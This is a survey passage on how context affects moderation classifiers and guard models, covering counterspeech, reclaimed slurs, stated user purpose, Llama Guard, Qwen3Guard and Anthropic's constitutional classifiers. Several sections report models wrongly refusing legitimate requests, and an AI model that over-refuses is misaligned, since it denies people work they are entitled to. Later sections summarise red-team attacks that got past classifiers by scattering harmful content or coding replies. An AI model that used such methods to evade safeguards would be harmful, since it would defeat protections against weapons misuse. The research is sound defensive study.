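Penzo and colleagues' main experiment confirms that a standard classifier can use the parent comment when the task requires it. They took debates from Kialo, a website where each claim supports or opposes the claim above it, and trained a relative of BERT to tell which. Its F1 was 72.8% with the target claim alone and 81.2% with the parent added, using only a separator token to mark the boundary between them.

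Adding the rest of the thread lowered the score slightly, to 80.5%. Also marking who wrote each claim raised it to 83.7%, and adding times raised it to 83.9%. But with about 6,400 training examples, every version that used the whole thread did worse than the version with only the target. The versions with thread structure needed between 24,000 and 49,000 examples to match the one that used just the parent and target. Menini and colleagues' collection is only 7% of the size of the Kialo dataset, so it may be too small to show whether whole threads help detect abuse.

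Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, report the largest gains for abuse detection, but their experiment does not test whether the parent tweet changes a reply's meaning. They used 153,144 replies to tweets, labelled by Perspective with manual checks on its output. Perspective scores each text alone, so a reply would have received the same label under any parent. Some replies may read differently to a person who sees the parent, but the labels do not reflect that difference.

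Their results also depend heavily on which features they added. Four kinds of classifier reached F1 scores between 70% and 84% from the reply's text alone. None of the four did better with a feature set that the researchers describe as the text of both tweets. The improvements came from counts and scores such as text length, hateful words, hashtags and sentiment, many of which describe the reply itself. The three most important text statistics were the reply's length in characters, its average sentence length and its number of common words such as "the". The best score is hard to trust because one classifier reached 91% with two groups of these features but fell to 56% when the researchers added information about the parent tweet's author.

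These differences explain much of the disagreement. Showing the preceding comment helps when annotators' labels often depend on it and the classifier has enough examples to learn how. It adds little when most harmful messages are explicit or when annotators labeled each message without seeing the one before it. A random sample of ordinary comments contains too few context-sensitive ones to teach a classifier much or to make a visible difference in its overall score.

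### Newer models

More recent language models have not changed the result for hate speech. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested classifiers on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments. Each classifier had to decide whether a reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the preceding comment. The best classifier's F1 for hate speech was 86% with or without the preceding comment. Its average F1 across all three tasks was 82.0% with the preceding comment and 81.6% without it.

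The average can also hide large losses. One smaller model improved overall from 79.0% to 79.3%, while its F1 on replies that annotators labelled hateful fell from 55% to 37%. Another lost 2.0 points on average.

The best classifier's F1 for agreement rose only from 71% to 72% when it was shown the parent comment, which is surprising because nobody can properly judge whether a reply agrees with a comment without reading that comment. The training set was small, at about 5,900 pairs, but on Kialo the parent was still useful with about 6,400 examples. Noisy labels probably contributed. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.5 for the agreement labels and 0.46 for hate speech in English, whereas Kialo's moderators check every label. When annotators disagree this often, a classifier that uses the parent correctly will still contradict many of the labels.

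The classifiers in that study were all relatively small models that the researchers trained for the task. With a large general-purpose model, the parent comment can be included in the prompt. Yue did this in October 2026 on replies from Civil Comments, using models that included Claude Haiku 5.5 and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B.

Showing Haiku the parent comment worsened an error related to its over-flagging of the word "you", even though the parent reveals whom the reply is addressing. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku flags more of them, although the crowd does not. With each level of replies, Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.29 percentage points more than the crowd's without the parent, and by 1.59 points more with it. Yue then took pairs in which at least one comment addressed someone and rewrote "you" in the third person in both comments. This removed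 only 25% of the excess rise, so Haiku was also reacting to something else in the exchange.

Yue also found that the parent affected models and people differently. The measure is a risk ratio, which compares how often replies to toxic comments are toxic with how often replies to other comments are. On the news comments that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, these were the ratios:

| Who labelled the replies | Without the parent | With the parent |
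|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Haiku | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Gemma | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Qwen | 1.70 | 0.98 |

Human raters found toxicity more concentrated in replies to toxic comments when they could see the parent comment than when they couldn't. The models found it less concentrated there when shown the parent, and for Qwen the association between toxic parents and toxic replies disappeared.

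Yue attributes part of the models' fall to a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks milder beside a toxic parent comment. Among replies that the original crowd had called toxic, Haiku without the parent flagged 68% of those answering toxic comments and 65% of those answering civil ones. Adding the parent raised these rates to 69% and 73%, so Haiku's recall rose by eight points on replies to civil comments but by only one point on replies to toxic ones. Qwen showed a wider gap with the parent, flagging 17% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 27% of those to civil ones.

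The evidence that human raters move the other way is weaker. Raters who saw the parent comment called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, or about 120. If about 7.6% of the parents were toxic, as in the corpus as a whole, only about 25 of those toxic replies had a toxic parent. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of 3.36 is then 2.2 to 5.2, which includes the ratio of 2.48 for raters who did not see the parent. Some of the rise may also have occurred because raters who saw the parent were stricter about what they called toxic. Using only the original crowd's votes, Yue found that the ratio rose from 1.96 to 3.72 when the share of votes needed to call a comment toxic increased from 30% to 80%.

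Much more data supports the fall in the models' ratios. It appeared in every model that Yue tested on the full set of reply threads (1.25 million comments). Because of the contrast effect, adding the parent comment to the prompt may help moderators least in hostile threads, where toxic replies are most common.

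## Quoted words and the speaker's purpose

The parent comment is only one kind of context that can change what a message means. A writer may repeat hateful words to condemn them, and people may ask a chatbot the same question for very different reasons. Reading more of the thread often doesn't settle these cases, because the harm depends on the writer's purpose.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Reporting what someone else said is also mention, so a person who writes that a politician called immigrants parasites has not called them parasites. Counterspeech, which challenges hateful or false claims, relies on mention because it is hard to rebut a claim without repeating part of it. People who write informally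 often leave out the quotation marks that would make the mention obvious.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can make this distinction. They used pairs of texts, each consisting of a hateful or misleading statement and a rebuttal. Experts wrote the rebuttals of hate speech, while social media users and recruited writers wrote the rebuttals of misinformation, many of which were about COVID-19 vaccines. The longest phrase that a rebuttal shared with the statement it answered averaged only 3.4 words.

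The researchers first asked each model whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 had the lowest overall error rate but misclassified 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation as use. It made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified fewer rebuttals (7% and 8%) but classified half of the real misinformation as mention.

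In a separate task, the models and several ordinary classifiers had to decide whether each text was hate speech or misinformation. They should not have flagged any of the rebuttals.

| System | Looking for | Counterspeech flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (ToxiGen version) | Hate speech | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | Hate speech | 20.0% | 36.7% |
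| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hate speech | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa fake-news classifier | Misinformation | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misinformation | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 10.2% | 8.0% |

HateBERT, which is meant to detect hate speech, flagged a slightly larger share of the counterspeech than of the hate speech. The fake-news classifier flagged nearly everything, whether true or false. GPT-4 did much better, but a platform that removed everything the model flagged would still delete about one in ten of these rebuttals.

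Gligorić and colleagues then checked whether the two kinds of error occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech it had misclassified as use, compared with 4.5% of the counterspeech it had correctly classified as mention. This fits the idea that confusing mention with use leads to wrongful removal but doesn't prove it, since a subtle rebuttal may be hard to classify in both tasks.

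GPT-4 also flagged counterspeech about hatred of Jewish people more often (12%) than counterspeech about hatred of women or migrants (about 1%). It flagged 29% of the hate-speech rebuttals that contained quotation marks (two of seven) and 7% of those that didn't (six of 83), even though quotation marks should help a reader recognise a mention. These counts are very little evidence. The misinformation rebuttals showed the same pattern, at 25% and 10%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language.

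### Teaching the distinction in a prompt

Changing the prompt while keeping the texts the same gives better evidence that the confusion causes wrongful flags. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention and told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. They also tried worked examples without the definition. The fullest prompt combined all three and told the model to reason step by step about whether the words were used or mentioned before giving a verdict.

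| Prompt for GPT-4 | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate caught | Counterspeech flagged as misinformation | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Definition and instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| All of these, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The fullest prompt removed 83% of the wrongful hate-speech flags and 59% of the wrongful misinformation flags, but it lowered recall by 2.4 percentage points on both tasks. The samples were small, and the hate-speech figure is consistent with a drop from 23 errors to four. For hate speech, the prompt prevents about seven wrongful flags per hundred rebuttals but misses about two more of every hundred hateful posts. It therefore reduces total errors unless hateful posts outnumber rebuttals by more than about three to one.

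Hateful users can also exploit a prompt that excuses harmful language when it is only mentioned. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can present harmful content as counterspeech, or use counterspeech to harass those they disagree with. They also note that people dispute whether mentioning certain slurs is ever acceptable. The test measured neither problem, because all its rebuttals were sincere.

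### How filters treat counterspeech

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier set of tests, gave much worse results. The researchers first interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom complained that filters caught people who were calling out abuse. They then wrote 3,728 short test cases, each with a clear label. In 173 cases, someone quotes a hateful sentence to denounce it, as in "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." Another 141 denounce hate by referring to it without quoting it in full.

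Perspective passed only 15.6% of the cases with quotations and 18.4% of the others, so it flagged more than four in five. Two versions of BERT passed between 27% and 33%. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, passed about 80%, but mostly because it hardly flagged anything. It caught only 9% of the hateful cases, while Perspective caught 89.5%.

Perspective flagged about 84% of the counterspeech with quotations in *HateCheck* but only about 20% of the counterspeech in the later study. Differences between the texts probably explain much of this gap. *HateCheck* cases average nine words, so a quoted insult can make up half the message, whereas the experts' rebuttals shared only a few words with the claims they answered. Jigsaw also replaced Perspective's model between the two studies. *HateCheck* can show that a filter wrongly flags counterspeech, but its error rates do not predict how much ordinary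 counterspeech the filter would remove.

Later audits suggest that commercial filters still depend heavily on particular words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They found that the services over-flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs while missing implicit hate. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to test accounts on the streaming site Twitch. Its automatic moderator let through up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but removed all of these messages when the researchers added slurs to them.

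A filter may give counterspeech a high score for reasons other than confusing mention with use. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) reports that expert-written counterspeech averaged 0.745 on an offensiveness classifier that runs from 0 to 1, and attributes this to the hateful claims that counterspeech restates. But the same kind of text averaged less than 0.08 on a toxicity score, and every group of texts in the comparison scored high for offensiveness. Without scores for ordinary text, we can't rule out that the classifier gives high scores to everything on these subjects.

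### Current models and guard models

More capable models still have trouble separating harsh wording from harmful intent. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models to apply one narrow rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording but exempted mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the text. Another covered the writer's harmful intent and excluded quotation, criticism and neutral reporting.

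To get a reference label for each rule, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score every text from 0 to 10 on several qualities. For the intent rule, let $h$ be how strongly the text concerns harm, $a$ how far the writer approves of it or urges it, and $n$ how far the writer stands back from it by quoting, criticising or reporting. The text breaks the rule if

$$h > 3, \quad a > 3 \quad \text{and} \quad a - n > 2.$$

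A post that quotes a threat to condemn it would have a high $h$, a low $a$ and a high $n$, so it would pass. Under the formula, whether words count as mention depends on the writer's stance, regardless of quotation marks.

On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of the comments that broke the wording rule but classified only 63% of all comments correctly, so at least five in six of its mistakes were false alarms. Under the intent rule, it found only 33% of the violations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models react too strongly to mild, joking or quoted language and too weakly to implicit hostility.

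The size of these errors is uncertain because GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores, so some of GPT-5.2's apparent mistakes may be disagreements between the two models about borderline comments. On a dataset from OpenAI, the researchers' labels matched the existing ones for 86% of texts under the wording rule and 75% under the intent rule. GPT-5.2's recall for harmful intent was much higher on that dataset, at 90%, so its difficulty with intent depends on the kind of text.

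Reclaimed slurs present a similar problem, since members of a group may affectionately use a word that outsiders use as an insult. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts from a collection introduced in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Each post contains one of three slurs, and at least five people from the affected community had judged how the writer was using it. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile use as harmful.

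None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's judgements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. However, the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only defined the task. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from information that the models didn't have. WildGuard is also designed to check chatbot requests and responses, so social media posts are an unusual input for it.

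### The wampum belt

In August 2021 an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt on Facebook. Wampum belts are traditional works of woven shells that record stories, and this one was about the unmarked graves found at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", quotes a slogan associated with the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children. The artist explained the images and wrote that the work's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story."

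The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision describes how Facebook removed the post as hate speech, although nobody had reported it. The board is an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta. One classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech, but with low confidence. Another predicted that many people would see it, so the system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. When the artist appealed, another reviewer upheld the removal. Meta restored the post only after the board chose the case, and later called the removal an enforcement error.

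Two people made the decisions after the automated system started the process, and both could have read the artist's explanation. Meta could not say why they had made the same mistake. Its public rules allowed people to share hate speech in order to condemn it, if they made their intent clear. Internally, Meta told moderators to lean towards removal when the intent was unclear, and warned them that even a clear statement of intent might not be enough. The board found that the quotation marks should have made a reviewer look more closely and that the post as a whole plainly condemned the slogan.

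The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reports on another case in which the Oversight Board said that people and automated systems too often flag posts that oppose antisemitism.

### The same question in different settings

A quotation leaves clues in the text about the speaker's purpose, but a request to a chatbot may contain none. A nurse checking a prescription, a novelist plotting a murder, and a person planning to poison someone could all use exactly the same words to ask how much of a medicine would be fatal.

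To study the effect of the setting, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) kept each question in *CASE-Bench* the same and changed the description of who was asking and why. They based these descriptions on contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research in which the appropriateness of sharing information depends on the people involved and the norms that apply to them. The Stanford AIMS Lab page for the benchmark lists 450 questions, each with one safe and one unsafe setting, and about 21 human judgements for each of the 900 question-setting pairs.

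The setting changed what people considered safe (p < 0.0001). Models' judgments also changed with the setting, though not always as people's did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human majority on 89% of items, Llama 3 70B on 86%, GPT-4o mini on 81% and GPT-4o on 78%. A model that ignored the setting would have matched people on only 50% if their verdict had flipped with the setting for every question. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in safe settings, especially among commercial models, which would refuse some people whom human judges would help.

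These models are now old, but newer ones also misjudge harmless material. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had models classify about 1,400 items, half of them harmless, from seven safety benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Among small open models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Guard models raised fewer false alarms overall, although several missed more harm outside their documented categories. One benchmark consists of prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and even the more balanced models wrongly flagged these more often than ordinary dialogue.

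Refusals can be common even when people have a good reason to ask. Scale Labs found that models refused outright 12.2% of requests from people defending computer systems against attack. The rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure. All the requests were legitimate, so the study measured only wrongful refusals, and a model that also answered every attacker would get a perfect score.

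RefusalBench, a leaderboard that includes 2026 models, counts both kinds of error. A model's score is its refusal rate on 75 prompts it should refuse minus its refusal rate on 235 benign ones, so a perfect model scores 1. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refuses more than 90% of prompts and scores 0.09. Mistral Large 3 refuses almost nothing and scores 0.01. Both scores are low because neither model distinguishes well between prompts it should refuse and benign ones.

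### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

*CASE-Bench* presents the setting as a fact. In a real chat, the model usually has only the user's word for it, and anyone can claim to be a nurse. How much such a claim should matter depends on how often honest and dishonest users make it:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

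Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question means harm, and that 20% of the harmless users mention a medical job. If 20% of the harmful users also mention one, the claim is not evidence of intent either way. If the model starts giving fuller answers to people who mention a medical job, harmful users have a reason to do so more often. Once 80% of them do, a person who makes the claim is four times as likely to mean harm as before. But about 996 of every 1,000 people making the claim are still harmless, so refusing all of them would mostly turn away harmless users.

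Models sometimes treat a stated purpose as a warning sign. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small test, with 100 prompts and four models, in which adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. The test cannot show whether the models had learned that people often use such phrases as a pretext or simply reacted to the word "safety".

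A person's other requests may reveal more about their purpose than their own description of it, but a filter that classifies one message at a time cannot use those requests.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

If a chatbot can't find out why someone is asking, it can decide what to reveal by considering the harm the answer could do, whoever receives it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The paper begins with a problem in OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. When asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material in two different wordings, o3 answered the more neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

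The new training encourages three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests fully, gives general information when the details would be dangerous, and otherwise declines while offering safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and learns from scores, each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. Its reward is

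$$r = h \times s.$$

A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0, however useful it is. A bare refusal might have $s = 1$ but $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer with $h = 0.6$ would get 0.6, so the model learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow. Warnings and safer alternatives also raise the helpfulness score when the model cannot do what the user asked.

OpenAI tested this on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5's thinking version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the prompt's purpose was unclear and by 10 points when a harmful purpose was stated or strongly implied. GPT-5 was also newer and stronger in other ways, so the researchers compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse.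 They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing version more helpful in 30%. In this controlled test, the new training mainly made answers more helpful while keeping them about as safe.

The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the smaller model with the new training did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues say these additional failures were probably less severe.

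OpenAI still gives intent some weight. If a user openly says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information it would give to others. It is reasonable to believe a stated harmful purpose more readily than a good one, because people have an obvious motive to invent a good purpose but seldom a harmful one.

The method limits the help legitimate experts receive because other users require caution. GPT-5 withheld the figures for the fireworks question and instead suggested professional standards and the manufacturer's data sheet. A licensed display operator would get the same limited answer. The training also depends on the model recognising when general information becomes usable instructions. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested this by keeping a task the same while changing the purpose stated or implied in the prompt. Models' answers were sometimes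 unsafe even when abstract, and minor paraphrases could change whether the models helped. Models are still sensitive to exact wording, although judging the answer was supposed to make it matter less.

This solution is also of little use to a forum. A chatbot can leave dangerous details out of its answer, but a comment filter has to classify words that someone else has already written, which still requires distinguishing use from mention.

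### Letting the operator decide

The company that runs a service often knows more about its users than any single message reveals. A hospital can tell a filter that the people asking about drug doses are its staff, and a publisher can tell it to expect violent fiction. This is easy to try with guard models that take a written policy as input. The example policy in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists material the filter should allow, including journalism about war, fictional violence, and records of hate collected for counterspeech.

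The same list allows "authorized penetration testing", in which a company hires someone to attack its own computer systems. A filter can read a request for help with such an attack but not the contract that authorises the attack, so it lacks the facts it needs to apply the policy's exception.

Filters also differ in how well they follow added instructions. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed slurs were not violations. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the statement may have helped a little, but it also made the model more likely to miss real abuse. Adding definitions improved GPT-4o's results and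 made Llama 3's worse. Chance and Chang report no such comparison for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, because those models' output format does not vary with the prompt.

Relying on the operator means that the same request may succeed in one app and fail in another, and a person with harmful aims will look for the app with the loosest policy. This approach also fails if a service meant for hospital staff lets in the public, or if an operator describes its users falsely.

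### Verifying users

A service can check a person's identity, employer or professional licence before it gives access to more sensitive answers. This would help the defenders in the Scale Labs data, many of whom presumably work for organisations that could vouch for them. It also makes false claims harder, since someone pretending to be a nurse would need a forged or borrowed credential instead of a sentence in a prompt.

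But a licence doesn't show what someone intends to do. A real nurse can plan a poisoning, and a thief can use a nurse's account. Verification may still discourage misuse, because the service would know whom to investigate afterwards. However, users would lose their anonymity, and the service would have to store records linking real names to sensitive questions. People with legitimate reasons but no credential, such as novelists, students and hobbyists, would still get only the more cautious answers.

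## Filters that read the prompt and the reply together

An exchange classifier judges a chatbot's reply together with the prompt it answers. Every reply answers a prompt, so at least this much context is always available. Some companies instead run one classifier on the prompt and another on the reply, and the one that checks the reply never sees the prompt.

### Why a reply can be unreadable alone

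Suppose a film website offers a chatbot that may discuss plots but must not give away endings. A visitor asks whether the murderer is either the gardener or the cook, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, the second one." The question breaks no rule, because the chatbot could have declined to answer it. The answer on its own doesn't show what "the second one" refers to. A filter has to read both to detect that the chatbot has given away the ending.

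More training would not help a classifier that sees only replies. The best score it can give a reply $r$ is an average over all the prompts $p$ that might have come before it:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid r) = \sum_p P(p \mid r)\, P(\text{harmful} \mid p, r).$$

If one in 10,000 uses of "Yes, the second one" gives away an ending, the correct score for those words alone is 0.0001, and a filter with any sensible threshold would let them through. A separate prompt classifier could prevent the leak only by blocking the question, even when the chatbot would not have revealed the ending. An exchange classifier can allow the question and block this answer.

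### What a guard model receives

Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues released in December 2023, is the template for many later guard models. Its input is a single block of text containing, in order, whose messages to check, the policy, the conversation with each message labeled by who wrote it, and the format for the answer. Because the answer begins with the verdict, an operator can use the model's probability for the word "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it, as with Perspective.

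A user's message and the assistant's reply can get different verdicts in the same conversation. In an example from Inan and colleagues, the user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which violates the category for criminal planning.

Inan and colleagues also trained the model to apply only the policy it was given. For some harmful examples, they deleted every violated category from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had memorised which requests sound bad would get these examples wrong.

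### Accepting a conversation without training on one

Llama Guard's format allows any number of turns, but its training data contained no conversation longer than one exchange. Inan and colleagues took only the first human message from each conversation in a collection that Anthropic had published. They had a Llama model write new replies, some helpful and some refusing, and in-house experts labelled each prompt and reply. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs for training and the rest for testing.

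The experts saw the prompt when they labelled the reply, so the model could learn how a question changes the meaning of its answer. It had no examples of how an earlier exchange changes the meaning of a later one. The test pairs came from the same collection, so they can't be used to check whether the model learned this anyway. On those pairs it scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies on a measure of precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

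A guard model may handle longer conversations without being trained specifically on them, since its underlying language model was trained on plenty of text in which one sentence depends on another. But a model that is given context may not use it well. In Yue's experiments, showing language models the parent comment moved their judgments further from those of human raters on one measure.

The wording of the 2023 instruction is also ambiguous. The model must assess "User" or "Agent" in the conversation, which could mean everything that speaker has written or only the latest message. These are the same in a conversation with one exchange, so the training data could not teach the model which was meant. If an operator supplies ten exchanges and the assistant's second reply was harmful, the model may call the conversation unsafe every time it checks a later reply.

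### Two later guard models

Meta's newer instructions, in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, explicitly tell Llama Guard 4 to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the assistant. The operator leaves out the reply when checking a user's message, but must include the user's message when checking a reply, because Meta considers it important context. In the sample conversation, the user asks the colour of an apple and then the colour of the sky, and the guard model has to judge only the final answer, "its blue". It also receives the apple exchange, so it judges the last message in the context of everything before it, which is the function that an earlier section wrote as $f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$.

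Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses almost the same instruction. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can also label content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force. When the model classifies a reply, it adds a line stating whether the assistant refused.

It is unclear how much either model learned from longer conversations. Meta's model card for the previous version, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, describes training conversations that are "either single-turn or multi-turn" but doesn't give proportions. Hugging Face's copy of the newer card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists that data among the training material, along with new examples in several languages and with several images. Zhao and colleagues break down their 1.19 million training examples by language and by whether each is a prompt or a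 reply, but not by number of turns.

| | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Last user or assistant message | Last user or assistant message |
| Verdicts | Safe, unsafe | Safe, controversial, unsafe |
| Training examples | Total not stated | 1.19 million |
| Multi-turn training data | Some, share not stated | Not stated |
| Separate accuracy for long conversations | None reported | None reported |

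The "controversial" label has less to do with context than its definition suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained stricter and more lenient versions of the classifier by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples, then gave the label to items on which the versions disagreed. They did not ask people whether a message would be harmful in some settings and harmless in others. Their method finds borderline cases, but "Yes, the second one" isn't borderline on its own, so both versions would probably call it safe.

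On the English benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, their largest model has an average F1 of 83.9% on replies and 90.0% on prompts, compared with 67.5% and 75.9% for Llama Guard 4. But the 90.0% depends on counting "controversial" as either safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever scored better. With either choice fixed throughout, the prompt average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a competitor, PolyGuard. The comparison also disadvantages Llama Guard 4, because it was trained on a different policy from those the benchmarks use.

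Meta's scores for Llama Guard 3 differ widely between two internal tests. On the newer test, Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% on English replies. According to Hugging Face, its recall is four points higher than Llama Guard 3's and its false-positive rate three points lower, so the older model must have scored about 65% and 14%. Meta had earlier reported 93% and 4% for Llama Guard 3 on a different test. The newer test gives every category equal weight, which may explain part of the drop.

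Operators can use these models on prompts, replies, or both. Checking the prompt stops harmful requests before the chatbot processes them, while checking the reply lets the chatbot try to answer a suspicious request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking replies, but it also caused more refusals.

### Anthropic's separate classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples from the list, and the researchers used them to train one classifier for prompts and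 another for replies.

As Claude wrote, the output classifier estimated after each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. The system cut the reply off if the estimate passed a threshold. The classifier had access to the reply so far but not the prompt.

On a sample of attacks from human testers, about 14% succeeded against a Claude model that had only its ordinary safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The version in these tests blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was far too much. A later version, with a constitution for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

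Sharma and colleagues knew that some replies would be impossible to understand without their prompts, so they trained the input classifier to block any prompt that tried to produce such a reply, for example by setting up a code. The input classifier therefore had to predict, before Claude had written anything, which replies the output classifier would be unable to judge.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could still succeed by scattering harmful content through a long input or by obtaining replies that made sense only when read with the prompt. Disguising a request usually makes the model's answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gap suggests that other attacks might lower accuracy less.

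### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one. It first judges the prompt, then keeps judging the reply together with the prompt as the model writes each small batch of tokens. On the film website, such a classifier could let the visitor's question through and stop the chatbot at "the second one".

The researchers gave their usual input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the reply as well as the prompt, without training it specially for exchanges. Its results suggest that a guard model can use context even when it wasn't specifically trained to, so the gap in Llama Guard's training data doesn't prove that it fails on longer conversations.

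To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for attacks that would get a model to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell from 19 to 9 per million queries.

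These counts are small, so the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, but they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The time needed to find an attack also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break, but this evidence rests on even fewer cases. Four attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

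The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the older design and Claude Opus 4 in the newer one. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A bigger problem is that the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku. The exchange classifier therefore had both more context and a more capable model than the old output classifier, and either could explain the improvement. A cleaner test would run the same classifier on the same replies with and without their prompts.

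### Why checking a growing reply is expensive

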